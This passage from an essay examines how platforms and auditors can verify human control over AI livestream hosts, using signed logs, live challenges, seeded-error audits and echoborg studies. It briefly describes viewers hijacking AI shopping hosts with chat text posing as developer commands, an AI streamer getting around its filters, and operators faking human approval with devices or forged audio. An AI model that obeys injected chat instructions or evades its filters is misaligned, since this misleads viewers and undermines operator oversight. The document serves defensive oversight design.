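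Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and Li treats this as a test of the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. That is consistent with humans operating those accounts. But every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand, so a quick return shows that the owner was attentive but doesn't show whether they wrote the posts. Li's other signals, such as promotional language, had no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean they measure different things, but it also means they don't corroborate the classification.

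*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimated from posting patterns and owners' profile disclosures that only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters had some human steering. The two estimates cover much the same fortnight but differ by a factor of about three, perhaps partly because they count different things as steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that humans write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so in that sense a human had shaped almost everything on the site. But an owner who wrote such a file in January and never checked on the agent again was not in live control of it in February.

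Nobody would have had to guess if Moltbook had kept a trustworthy record of what triggered each post.

### A signed log, entry by entry

An input log records what the handler does at the console, including each click, typed word and second with the microphone open. It is the first evidence in this series that concerns control and not just identity. But if the operator keeps the log in an ordinary file, an employee can add fake clicks after a complaint arrives. Four safeguards make such tampering much harder.

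The console first needs a device key. A chip in the console creates a pair of cryptographic keys and signs every entry with the private key, which never leaves the chip. The platform holds the matching public key, so it can check that a signature came from that console.

Each entry also needs a time that the operator can't choose. The operator could set the console's clock wrong, so the platform sends the console a new random number every minute, and the console includes the latest one in each entry. An entry can't be older than the number in it. At the end of each minute, the console sends back a short code computed from its latest entry, so that entry can't be newer than the code.

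That code is a hash. A computer calculates it from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, which links them in a chain:

hash of entry n = H(time, random number, input, hash of the output, hash of entry n − 1)

The last addition, the hash of the output, ties the handler's click to the exact words Lili spoke, so the operator can't present a genuine click as approval of some other sentence. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents also uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction, and other researchers have proposed making each authorisation usable only once.

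Suppose Lili's operator says a handler approves every answer. The log excerpt below shortens the hashes to four characters and shows Lili's words in place of the hash the log would store.

| Entry | Time | Input at the console | Output | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | 20:14:02.1 | Accept pressed 4.6 seconds after the draft appeared | "The jar holds 50 millilitres." | 7be0 | 93fa |
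| 312 | 20:14:41.0 | None; a timer released the draft after 8 seconds | "Yes, it's completely natural, so you can use it all through pregnancy." | 93fa | c218 |
| 313 | 20:14:45.2 | Stop pressed | Sentence cut off after ten words | c218 | 0e6d |
| 314 | 20:14:52.7 | Handler's microphone open for 4.8 seconds | "Sorry, that was wrong. Please ask your doctor before you use it." | 0e6d | 41ac |

The handler was responsible for two of the three sentences. She released the model's sentence about the jar and spoke the correction herself. The sentence about pregnancy was released by a timer, which the operator had set to avoid awkward silences, so the operator's claim that a handler approves every answer is false.

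Suppose the operator changes entry 312 to "Accept pressed". The entry's hash is no longer c218, but entry 313 still contains c218, so the chain breaks. To repair it, the operator would have to rebuild and re-sign every later entry, and the new chain would not match 41ac, the hash the platform already has from that evening.

The platform must also compare the log with its own recording of the stream. If Lili spoke 90 sentences and the log has entries for 80, the other ten bypassed the console.

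A signature protects an entry only after the console has written it. The chip signs whatever the console's software gives it, so an operator could write software that reports "Accept pressed" when no one is there. Hardware attestation keeps the operator from installing such software unnoticed. When the console starts, the chip also signs a hash of the running software, and the platform compares it with the hash of a version that an independent reviewer has examined.

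An operator can fake human approval by plugging in a device that imitates a keyboard and sends "accept" every few seconds, with some variation to look human. A signing chip in the accept button would stop this, but a small motor could still press the button.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes linking individual mouse clicks to agents as probably infeasible and raises the question of whether to link groups of actions instead. Linking actions is easier on a console than on the open internet because one operator runs both the button and the persona.

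### Matching a performer to the persona

If a performer drives Lili, the operator can produce stronger evidence than clicks by recording the performer's microphone or motion-capture data and comparing it with what Lili said and did. The software takes a moment to convert the performer's voice and movements into Lili's, so Lili should follow the performer by a short, steady delay, perhaps 0.3 seconds. If Lili moves first and the performer follows, the performer is imitating Lili.

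A match is very unlikely by chance. Suppose somebody unconnected with Lili is talking nearby and starts a sentence every ten seconds or so. The chance that one of those starts falls within the right fifth of a second is about 2 per cent. The chance of this happening for five of Lili's sentences in a row is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about one in 300 million.

Forgery is a bigger worry than chance. The operator could take Lili's finished audio, alter the voice, shift it back by 0.3 seconds and call it the performer's recording. To prevent this, the microphone has to sign the sound as it captures it, just as the console signs clicks. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that the value of photos and video as evidence may depend on proof that they came directly from a camera. Somebody could still play forged audio through a loudspeaker in front of the microphone, but recording face movements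 as well would make this harder.

This evidence is available only for personas with a performer. A handler who approves drafts produces only clicks, so her operator can offer no evidence beyond the signed log.

### Whose decision it was

The hired presenter who reads out whatever a model writes would pass every check so far. She is a real, unique person at her desk, and a signed microphone proves that her voice produced every word. A performer with an earpiece could do the same for Lili without the audience noticing. The operator could record the presenter's screen to show that it displayed no script, but she might be reading from a phone in her lap.

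All of these records trace a signal, so they can show that an output started with a finger, a voice or a face, but not where the decision came from. A better chip won't fix this, because when a handler repeats a model's words, the step between reading and speaking happens in her head, where the chip can't record it.

These records are still useful, partly because they can disprove a claim of human control. An entry showing that a timer accepted an answer, or that the answer was accepted faster than anyone could read it, is good evidence that nobody made a decision. The strongest records also reduce the money an operator can save by cheating. An operator that must match a live voice to every persona needs a person for each one, so it saves little by having them repeat what a model tells them. Those people can at least stop talking when a sentence sounds wrong. A click log is a much weaker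 safeguard because one person, or one motor, can click for many personas.

### What handlers give up

A click log records the handler's reaction time for each of the 540 answers in a six-hour shift. After 200 shifts the operator has more than 100,000 of these times, which show when the handler is tired, when she goes to the toilet and perhaps when she is ill. A manager could rank handlers by speed, as Cigna did with its doctors, and so encourage the rubber-stamping that the log is supposed to reveal. A signed microphone collects even more, including what the handler says to a colleague between answers.

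Germany requires continuous checks on the attention of remote drivers, who control cars in traffic. That much surveillance is hard to justify for someone who approves a shopping host's jokes about skin cream. I think a log of clicks is enough for most of what the host says, and an operator should keep recordings only for subjects where a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

Identifying handlers creates a separate risk. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity can expose people to doxxing and discourage whistleblowers. The warning is about users of agents, but handlers have at least as much to fear. For example, a handler who wants to report that her operator fakes its logs will hesitate if every entry has her name on it. The paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only when necessary, such as in a legal case. With a personhood credential,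 the platform would know the handler only by a pseudonym, though a recording of her voice could still identify her.

With hashes, an operator can prove a lot without giving the platform its recordings. The platform needs only the signed entries and the hashes, and the operator can keep the recordings for a few weeks. After the stream, an auditor picks some minutes at random, listens to them and checks them against the hashes. If software was really driving Lili in a tenth of the minutes, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. The operator can then delete the recordings, and nobody will have listened to more than half an hour of the handler's month. Deleting the recordings at once and keeping only a score for how well they matched would give the handler more privacy, but nobody could check the score.

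The handler should also get a copy of the log. If the viewer who asked about pregnancy is harmed and the operator blames the handler on shift, that handler can use entry 312 to prove that a timer released the answer.

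## How a livestreaming platform can check for a human

A signed log depends on a console that the operator has agreed to install, and a platform with thousands of sellers may have no such agreement. Without one, the platform has only the stream, the chat and the account to check. It can use these to find many streams that nobody is running, but it will struggle to tell whether a person on camera is making any decisions.

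The Beijing Internet Court has examined one platform's check in some detail. In December 2025 the platform, which the reports don't name, indefinitely banned a clothing company from livestreaming for passing off recordings as live. According to Beijing News, the company's account had hundreds of thousands of followers and had sold more than 100,000 items. The company sued to restore its access and asked for 50,000 yuan, arguing that a short suspension would have been enough.

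The platform submitted replays from November and December, some of streams that ran from early morning until late at night. The replays began with the host already describing a garment and ended mid-explanation. In places the voice sounded altered, or the picture froze and then jumped. Several viewers had complained, and the platform had already briefly suspended the account for the same offence. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

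The platform's reported evidence didn't include the simplest test, asking the host a question. A recording would fail that test, but Lili, an AI host, can answer. Her stream also has no splices, so most of the evidence against the clothing company would be missing in her case. To catch unattended AI hosts as well as recordings, a platform needs registration, automatic signals, a live challenge, human review, and sanctions that a seller can appeal.

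### Registration

Registration gives the platform someone to hold responsible, but dishonest operators can evade it cheaply. Douyin said in November 2026 that criminal gangs using its livestreams had bought real-name accounts in bulk, according to 钛媒体's *抖音：2026年以来协助有关部门捣毁44个违法犯罪团伙* (2026). Tide News, a Chinese news service, describes sellers of fake product tests who register small accounts under other people's identities and abandon them after a complaint.

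Registration is more useful if the platform asks how the operator will control the persona. A five-second pause before each answer is odd if the operator claims that a performer speaks for the persona, but normal if a handler approves drafts. Without that information, the platform could mistake the time a handler spends reading for a sign that no human is in control.

### What the stream gives away

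**Hours on air.** A person has to sleep, so if one registered performer streams for twenty hours a day, that is good evidence that something else is running the stream. Shorter streams reveal little. *Inside the world of live sellers* (Zachariah, 2026) introduces human sellers in Singapore with the prospect of talking for eight hours straight. An operator can stop Lili after eight hours, or register three performers and keep her on air all day. The signal still has some value in 2026 because a dishonest operator who shortens streams to avoid suspicion loses sales.

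A platform can check whether one verified performer is live on two accounts at once. If the conversations differ, she can't be controlling both. This is probably the best automatic signal, and better AI doesn't weaken it, though operators can evade it by buying identities for the extra accounts. The platform also can't see streams on a competitor's site, and a seller may legitimately broadcast the same show in two places.

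Software can easily detect a sales pitch that repeats word for word every forty minutes. This catches loops and prepared clips, but a language model can phrase the same pitch differently every time. Human sellers also repeat themselves, because new viewers keep arriving and asking the same questions.

Repetition across accounts is more revealing. In October 2026 CCTV News found many Douyin videos of Xiaohai, a tearful AI-generated boy who needed just one more order to win a sales contest. Sellers used apps to make new versions of him with different backgrounds and lines. These were short videos, but a platform could look for the same face, voice or life story across livestreams. It would have to allow for honest brands that use one character in several shops.

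**Reply delay** is now useless as evidence of a human. Long or very regular delays used to suggest a machine, but in 2026 a model can answer within a second, and its operator can add random pauses. A human host may take half a minute because she is finishing a sentence or hasn't seen the question.

An unexpected question in chat still exposes a recording, but a good answer no longer suggests that a person gave it. If a viewer asks Lili which of her jars would survive a fall downstairs, any current model will give a sensible answer.

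**Lips and voice.** Poor systems leave noticeable faults, such as a mouth that closes too late on a "b" or a voice that never takes a breath. CCTV found obvious traces in some of the Xiaohai videos, but others could pass for real. A platform that relies on such faults will mostly catch operators who use poor software. It may also flag people who use beauty filters or noise suppression, or who have a bad connection. The check is useless for a permitted virtual figure such as Lili, whose face is artificial even when a performer drives every movement.

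### Luo Yonghao's six hours

The livestream of Luo Yonghao's digital double on Baidu shows that these signals would have revealed little about a good system even in 2025. On 15 June, the double and a second avatar sold products for more than six hours, about as long as a human host might work. The stream made 55 million yuan in sales and, according to TechNode, outsold Luo's own May appearance on the platform in several electronics and food categories.

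Baidu says the system drew on a knowledge base of 13,000 items and produced 97,000 words of product description, with more than 8,300 avatar movements. Over six hours, the two hosts together averaged about 270 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace if Baidu was counting Chinese characters, as is usual. Fan (2025) watched the stream and, in *Digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce*, describes the avatars making eye contact, speaking in unison and engaging with viewers in real time.

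Neither public account describes what staff did during those six hours, including how many were on shift, whether anyone approved the answers, or who could have stopped the avatars. A celebrity's first show with so much money at stake probably had staff monitoring it, but that is a guess. The stream is good evidence that an avatar can sell, but it doesn't show whether one can safely do so unattended.

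Baidu was in a better position than most platforms to know whether a human was in control, because its own model powered the hosts. A platform that carries another company's avatar would have had to ask that company.

### What viewers notice, and what they type

Viewers' complaints helped the platform in the Beijing case, but they are less dependable with AI hosts, partly because viewers differ in how readily they recognise a synthetic host. Some recognised Xiaohai as synthetic, while a 79-year-old was so convinced he was real that they set out to visit him, thousands of kilometres away, until a railway police officer intervened.

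Even viewers who notice a fault may not mind it. Hu and Freeman analysed comments from a fan channel devoted to the AI streamer Neuro-sama. They sampled 1,891 comments of more than ten words from over 30,000 comments on 331 videos. One viewer found it "kind of cute" when Neuro-sama lagged while processing donations. Others read a mistimed blush as embarrassment, or random eye movements as attention to its creator, Vedal.

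The study shows why a platform shouldn't wait for viewers to complain about technical faults, since an audience that likes a character may treat its faults as personality. It can't show how often people mistake an AI host for a human, because these viewers knew that Neuro-sama was an AI, and fans who write long comments aren't typical viewers.

About 14 per cent of the comments dealt with the difficulty of moderating Neuro-sama, either during a stream or by improving its behaviour in the longer term. Viewers described filters that it got around and a creator who was sometimes too busy managing it. So a human can be on screen talking to the AI and still have trouble controlling it.

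Chat can influence how an AI host behaves. Some viewers of the AI streamer Neuro-sama thought it had learned to be mean because the audience rewarded meanness. They based this on their impressions rather than its training records, but an operator who tunes a host to please its chat could easily produce this result.

The quicker way to check is to type an instruction. A language model receives both the viewer's message and the operator's orders as text, and may follow the viewer's message instead of the orders. Viewers have made AI shopping hosts stop selling and do something silly by typing what looked like a command from the developer. The same weakness could let a viewer get Lili to promise a discount or a medical benefit.

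A platform can test Lili by posting a harmless but peculiar instruction in her chat from an ordinary-looking account. If she obeys at once, a model is very probably reading the chat and choosing her words. The platform learns almost nothing if she ignores it, because the operator may have blocked such tricks. A human performer might also play along for a laugh, so the platform should investigate further before banning her for obeying.

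### A live challenge

In a live challenge, the platform asks the host to do something that nobody could have prepared, within a time limit. It sends the request to the host's screen at a random moment and records whether the right action appears in the stream.

The time limit should match the level of human control the operator claims. A performer who is controlling Lili can raise three fingers within five seconds. If the platform allows a minute, a technician in the next room can hear an alert, sit down and pass the check. A host who has officially paused the stream should be exempt until she returns.

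The task a platform chooses for checking a host matters more each year. Asking the host to say a random word no longer works, because a synthetic voice can say anything. Asking the host to wave a hand in front of their face is a poor long-term test, because generated video keeps improving. Asking to see the room is also unreliable. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* records sellers who used synthetic backgrounds to misrepresent where products came from.

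Handling a real object is harder to fake. The platform could ask a presenter to pick up the second jar from the left, turn it over and cover the batch number with a thumb. A system would have to understand the request and generate convincing video of the hand, the jar and the covered number within seconds. I expect this test to work for longer than the others, but it may not work forever.

The public video of a virtual figure can't show whether a human is in control. If Lili raises three fingers when asked, either a performer moved her or software understood the request. The platform needs a private view of the performer for the few seconds of the check, or a fingerprint reader at the performer's desk. To protect the performer's privacy, it should delete the images soon after any appeal period ends.

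WeChat's video service already uses a broadly similar check for underage performers. It can require performers in a group stream to verify their identity if they look under age, according to 北京商报's *网信办整治团播乱象，处置违规直播间超7200个* (2026). Most performers needn't go through the check, because the platform asks for stronger evidence only when it has doubts about who is on screen.

Honest hosts will fail some challenges because they are helping a customer, have a slow connection, or can't raise an arm or speak. A platform should let disabled hosts arrange a suitable task in advance, and it should try again at another random time after one failure.

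### When half of the flags are wrong

Even a detector that seems accurate produces many false accusations when most streams are honest. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 streams have no human in control. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them produces 4,500 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 95,000 streams, it produces 4,750 false ones.

So if the platform banned every seller the detector flagged, it would punish more honest sellers than dishonest ones.

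A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that honest sellers whom the detector flags are no more likely than other honest sellers to fail it. Suppose the platform sends every flagged stream a live challenge with the same error rates as the detector. The challenge would confirm 90 per cent of the 4,500 correct flags and only 5 per cent of the 4,750 false ones.

| Stage | Streams without a human | Streams with a human | Share of flags that are correct |
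|---|---|---|---|
| All streams | 5,000 | 95,000 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| Also fail an independent challenge | 4,050 | 238 | 94% |
| Also fail a challenge with a shared weakness | 4,050 | 2,375 | 63% |

The last row shows the result if half of the wrongly flagged sellers also fail the challenge. This could easily happen if the detector flags slow replies and the challenge has a short time limit, because a seller with a bad connection would fail both. A platform gains much more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as simultaneous streams and a physical task, than by running two programs that both examine the lips.

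The second check causes the platform to miss more streams without a human. The detector missed 500, and the challenge lets another 450 go, so together they miss 19 per cent. Missing more of these streams to avoid false flags seems worthwhile if the penalty is a permanent ban. If the platform only adds a small label inviting viewers to be careful, it might accept more false flags.

The result also depends on how common the offence is. If only 1 per cent of streams lacked a human, the same detector would produce 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct. An independent challenge would raise that to 77 per cent. A platform therefore needs to estimate how common such streams are, which it can do by challenging a random sample of all streams, flagged or not. The sample also helps it measure how many of these streams the detector misses.

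Chinese platforms work on an even larger scale than the example. Douyin carried 128 million performance streams in 2025, more than 350,000 a day, according to 环球网's *2026抖音直播行业生态大会召开,各方共议直播行业多元、繁荣发展* (2026). At the example's rates, the detector would flag about 32,000 of them daily. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 337 people working eight-hour shifts. Challenging the flagged hosts first would cut the number of reviewers to about 156.

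Repeated flags need particular care because ten flags from the same program for the same voice are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The detector's mistakes probably won't fall at random. If they did, an honest seller who streams 200 times a year would get about ten false flags. But if her flat voice triggers the detector, it may flag her every time, and her record will look like that of a persistent offender. The court in Beijing gave weight to the clothing company's history, which was reasonable because each stream had its own visible splices.

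### Review, sanction and appeal

A human reviewer should watch the recording before seeing the detector's score, or she may defer to it. She also needs the challenge results, the account's history and the operator's description of how the persona is controlled. The recording should run for several minutes, since someone selling old stock in a monotone may seem automated in a ten-second clip but obviously human after five minutes.

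*97年创二代直播带货为何引热议？* (逛吃手记, 2026), a commentary on Chinese shopping streams, notes that the livestream measures require platforms to keep replays for at least three years, so a reviewer should have recordings to check. A replay can show splices and missed questions, but not who was at the controls. If the case depends on that, the reviewer has to ask the operator for its logs.

Under the measures, Chinese platforms can issue warnings, limit functions or traffic, suspend streams, close accounts, ban re-registration and use blacklists (Zhitongcaijing, 2026). For a first offence, I think a platform should normally stop the stream and require the operator to correct its description of the persona. A permanent ban makes sense when the operator has lied repeatedly and the platform has more than one kind of evidence.

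The Beijing court reasoned similarly. The judge said that moving from a short suspension to an indefinite ban was proportionate because the company had carried on after the earlier penalty. In its own summary, the court added that fake live streams give a seller an unfair advantage by lowering its costs. But the judge told platforms to publish their violation categories, penalty ranges and appeal routes, and to keep the necessary evidence.

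A seller can appeal effectively only if the platform tells her specifically what she did wrong. "Non-live content" is too vague, while "you failed challenges at 14:06 and 15:31, and here are the recordings" lets an honest seller respond. She could show, for example, that the first request never reached her screen. A different reviewer should decide the appeal, and the platform should offer a new, unannounced challenge, because a dishonest operator could hire a performer for a scheduled one.

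PPC Land notes that TikTok Shop's policy gives no success rates for appeals. These rates would help outsiders judge the checks. If reviewers overturned half of the appealed penalties, for example, the platform would have a serious problem with false flags. A low rate, however, might only mean that sellers found it too hard to appeal.

### What Douyin and TikTok Shop report

Douyin publishes many enforcement figures, but none appears to count streams that lacked a human in control.

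Douyin penalised more than 20,000 accounts and removed over 47,000 videos between 1 and 22 October 2026 in a campaign against invented personas, according to a notice carried by Beijing News. The Xiaohai accounts were among the notice's examples. The campaign covered short videos, and the offences included human actors pretending to be poor. In a separate campaign against malicious marketing with AI tools, Douyin penalised 507,000 accounts in about a month, and more than 300,000 of them resolved their violations by passing an exam on the rules. That figure comes from DoNews' *抖音集中整治AI恶意营销号，一月处置50.7万个违规账号* (2026), a software-written brief, so it needs confirmation.

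Douyin does report penalties for livestreams in other categories. It withdrew streaming rights from 4,025 accounts in the first half of 2026 or shortly after, in a crackdown on group performances, according to 钛媒体's *抖音启动“清朗·团播乱象整治”专项行动，年内已处置违规3万余人次* (2026). Offences included vulgar content and pressuring viewers to send paid gifts. Douyin's shopping arm removed more than 270,000 influencers in a year for serious violations, according to GMT8 Press' *More than 270,000 violating influencers have been cleared from Douyin* (2026), which links the enforcement mainly to false advertising.

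Yonnex Li (2026) reports in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* that the internet regulator had platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for failing to identify AI-generated material. These figures cover only missing labels, so they could include a performer who forgot the label and would exclude a correctly labelled Lili with nobody in charge.

There seem to be no public figures on enforcement of TikTok Shop's ban on AI voices. The platform may be enforcing it strictly, hardly ever, or mainly against sellers whom other people report. The Singaporean streamer Xiaxue, one of Zachariah's guests, complains that the rules about who gets flagged are uneven. That is one seller's impression, but TikTok could confirm or refute it by publishing data.

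A large total of banned accounts can mean that the platform is catching many offenders, that it has many offenders to catch, or that it is banning honest people. Tide News quotes an industry insider who says that bulk filters for AI figures and phrases such as "tested it myself" easily flag ordinary creators. Useful statistics would separate recordings, synthetic voices and virtual figures that no human is controlling, and would include the number of streams checked, challenges failed and penalties reversed.

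### A human voice with a chatbot's words

Even if these checks never mistook generated video for a person, an operator could still hire a presenter and send a model's answers to her earpiece.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried something similar in the late 1970s. He had one person repeat another's words during a conversation and called the combination a cyranoid, after Cyrano de Bergerac, who woos a woman through a better-looking man. Milgram never published a full study. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie of the London School of Economics revived the idea, and *Revisiting Milgram’s cyranoid method* describes their first experiments.

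*No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him* (Jarrett, 2015) describes an experiment in which 40 people each talked for ten minutes with a 26-year-old man. He spoke for himself with half of them, and with the other half he repeated words sent to him by radio from a 23-year-old woman in the next room. Nobody guessed that he was getting his words by radio.

The other experiment used a much greater mismatch. Small panels questioned a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old university professor for 20 minutes about themselves and subjects such as science and history. Sometimes the boy repeated the professor's answers, and sometimes the professor repeated the boy's. When the researchers asked directly afterwards, one person in 17 in each group thought somebody had fed the interviewee his answers. The rate was the same when the interviewee was speaking for himself, so the panels' suspicions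 did not help to show who was being fed answers.

*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) replaced the hidden person with chatbots and called the result an echoborg. A researcher typed what the participant said into a chatbot and read its reply into a microphone, and a woman with an earpiece repeated it. Forty-one people who had been told nothing about chatbots had a ten-minute conversation, either with her or with one of the same chatbots through text on a screen. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the woman.

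Fifteen of the 20 participants still suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some thought the study was about shyness or disabilities such as autism. They were hearing a machine's words but attributed the oddness to the person speaking them. A platform should worry that reviewers who treat stilted speech as a sign of AI could make the opposite mistake and attribute a shy or autistic seller's speech to a machine.

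In another of the experiments, people knew that one of two speakers was repeating a chatbot's words and had to say which. Eighteen of 20 chose correctly, so having a woman speak the words didn't hide their weakness from people who were looking for it. But the 2015 chatbots lost track of ordinary conversation. Current models rarely make that kind of mistake, so a reviewer who listens for it will find much less evidence of a chatbot.

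Delay wouldn't reliably expose the presenter either. In samples from these conversations, the woman took about four to six seconds on average to reply, largely because of the typing and the chatbots' response time. Speech recognition has since removed the need for a typist. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) reports that a practised speaker can repeat words about a quarter of a second after hearing them.

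That quarter of a second also limits her control. At 150 words a minute she is less than one word behind the model, so she starts each sentence before she knows how it ends. If the model says, "Yes, it's completely natural, so you can use it all through pregnancy," she has already spoken most of the sentence by the time she hears the last word. A presenter who reads from a screen can look ahead. Gillespie and Corti add that their expert speakers could easily speak this way for long periods because they didn't have to think about what to say. That makes the work comfortable, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch.

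This presenter would pass the platform's whole procedure. She is a verified person who works normal hours on one stream. She answers unexpected questions, her lips match her voice, and she can turn over any jar the platform chooses. She satisfies TikTok Shop's rule, as a presenter reading from a screen does. If software copies her on to Lili, she could also pass for the real person in Douyin's rule, although all of Lili's words come from the model.

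The peculiar instruction in the chat might still work, because the model could follow it and send the presenter something absurd to say, such as a dog's bark. She would probably notice and stop, even if she were paying little attention, but she could much more easily repeat a plausible false claim about skin cream. After all its checks, the platform could truthfully label the stream "live presenter", but it would have no grounds for adding that she controls what she says.

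## How an auditor can test whether the human has control

A platform that sees only the stream can't tell whether the person on camera decides anything. An auditor with inside access can test this by showing the handler a false answer and seeing whether she stops it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own direct testing.

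The auditor should define the claim, inspect the console and the handler's authority, sample the logs, run the tests, compute the results and report them, in that order. The auditor should set the pass mark before seeing any results, because otherwise they could choose one that the operator meets.

### A claim that could be false

The claim that a human is in control of Lili is too vague for an audit to disprove. An auditor could instead test whether, whenever Lili is live, a trained handler reads every answer before Lili speaks it and stops at least 95 per cent of those that could harm a viewer.

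The 95 per cent pass mark is a choice, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles people play in running AI systems, points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". But the auditor can work out how many dangerous claims a given pass mark would let through to viewers. If one draft in 500 makes a dangerous claim, a handler who reads 540 drafts a shift and misses 5 per cent of the dangerous claims will let one through about every 19 shifts, or roughly three a month with two shifts a day. That rate might be tolerable for exaggerations about wrinkles, but hardly for advice on pregnancy.

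Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also has to be translated into specific tests, because its readers stress different parts of it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses the overseer's ability to override the system, while *Constitutive vs. Corrective* stresses the requirement that people oversee it "effectively". If the ability to override is enough, an auditor can check the stop button, the training and the handler's authority in a day. If oversight has to be effective, the auditor must also find out what the handler does when something is wrong. The operator of a synthetic job interviewer should commission the longer audit, because a handler could pass the shorter one and still let every bad answer through.

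### At the console

The auditor should do the handler's job for half an hour on a private stream to see whether the leaflet appears next to the draft, how long an answer takes to read, and whether a countdown is running. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns article 14 into a list of questions, including whether overseers can change outputs outside predefined exceptional cases. Lili's handler might be able to reject only the drafts that software has already marked as risky, in which case the software determines what she can control.

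An operator can answer questions like these on paper, so the auditor should try each action and ask for records. To check the handler's authority, the auditor should ask for her contract and the rules for her bonus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overriding the AI must not harm the overseer's career where managers measure throughput. If the handlers who reject the most drafts have the lowest bonuses, the operator fails that condition regardless of its policy. The auditor should also talk to handlers without a manager present, preferably including one who has left.

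Asking handlers whether they feel in control is much less useful. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose the log shows that 97 per cent of Lili's drafts went out unchanged. Information theory puts a limit on how much the handler's choices to accept or change can have contributed. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information. A choice that nearly always goes the same way carries less:

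H = −0.97 × log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 × log₂ 0.03 = 0.0426 + 0.1518 ≈ 0.19 bits per message

Over a shift of 540 answers that comes to about 105 bits, as much as 105 tosses of a coin. (When the handler rewrites an answer, her new words add information that this sum leaves out.)

The entropy of a handler's decisions is only an upper limit on the information she contributes, and it depends only on how often she makes a change, so a low figure doesn't show that she has little control. Suppose the model is wrong in 3 per cent of its drafts. A careful handler who rejects exactly those drafts contributes 0.19 bits per message, all of it about whether the draft was wrong. A handler who rejects 3 per cent at random has the same entropy, but her choices carry no information about whether a draft was wrong. If the model then improves until it makes no mistakes, the careful handler's figure falls to zero, the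 same as that of a handler who accepts every draft without reading it.

The human's override rate is most useful when compared with the model's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes indicators for human review of AI-built software, concludes that an overseer who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate isn't proof of good oversight.

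The auditor can estimate how many errors got through by having an expert check a random sample of accepted drafts. If 299 drafts contain no false claim, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of accepted drafts contain one. But if the model makes a dangerous claim only once in 500 drafts, a sample of 299 has a 55 per cent chance of containing none even when the handler accepts everything. So a clean sample is evidence that Lili's accepted drafts are rarely false, but the auditor can learn almost nothing from it about whether her handler catches errors.

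The auditor should sample each kind of answer separately. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring process in which a manager may properly consider the successful candidates but reject others with a click because software gave them a low score. Lili's handler might likewise read the medical answers but approve the ones about refunds without reading them.

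The auditor also needs to know how many outputs never reached a human. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Even if those reviewers were excellent, their override rate would cover only the transcripts they reviewed.

### Planting errors that viewers can't hear

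The auditor has to introduce mistakes, because a good handler and an idle one look the same while the model is right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed scheme for describing and testing companies' AI agents, recommends showing reviewers materially wrong proposals and blocking those proposals before they can have any effect. If approval is a formality, the scheme treats the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

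The safest design for Lili never sends seeded errors to the system that produces her voice. The auditor's software shows the handler an invented question and a false draft answer between two real ones. The handler's click goes only to the auditor's record, and the next real draft then appears. A cheaper design puts seeded errors in the ordinary queue and relies on a filter to remove any that the handler accepts. If the filter fails once, Lili tells the public something false, such as that the cream cures eczema. The auditor should first test either design on a private stream, including what happens when the connection drops.

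A handler may accept a seeded error, notice it a second later, and take over to correct it. Viewers would then hear an apology for something Lili never said. The console should therefore show her that the error was a test as soon as she tries to retract the answer, and the auditor should record that she caught it late.

Monitoring is harder to test because the handler monitors by listening. The auditor can play a false sentence in the handler's headphones while viewers hear the real stream. The handler can't hear what Lili is actually saying during those few seconds, so a second person has to monitor the public stream.

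To test a presenter who repeats a model's words from an earpiece, an auditor needs a private stream with colleagues as the audience. If the presenter says "completely natural" to a colleague playing a pregnant viewer, she would probably have said it in public.

### A stopwatch for takeovers and stops

To be in control, a human has to notice mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that the overseer's interventions also have to work.

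To test a takeover, the auditor switches the model off without warning in the middle of a conversation and times the handler's response. Suppose the handler acknowledges the alert after 4 seconds, says "Hi, sorry about that" after 11, and correctly answers the viewer's question after 26. The takeover took 26 seconds, because the handler hadn't shown competent control until the correct answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles* therefore separates the time to acknowledge a handoff from the time to competent control. It also covers what information reached the human and what the agent did during the delay. If Lili kept promising refunds for those 26 seconds, having her go quiet during the handoff would help more than having a faster handler.

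The auditor should repeat the test at random times, including at the end of an uneventful hour, and report the slowest result as well as the average. Even if ten out of ten takeovers are fast, the true share of slow takeovers could be as high as 26 per cent.

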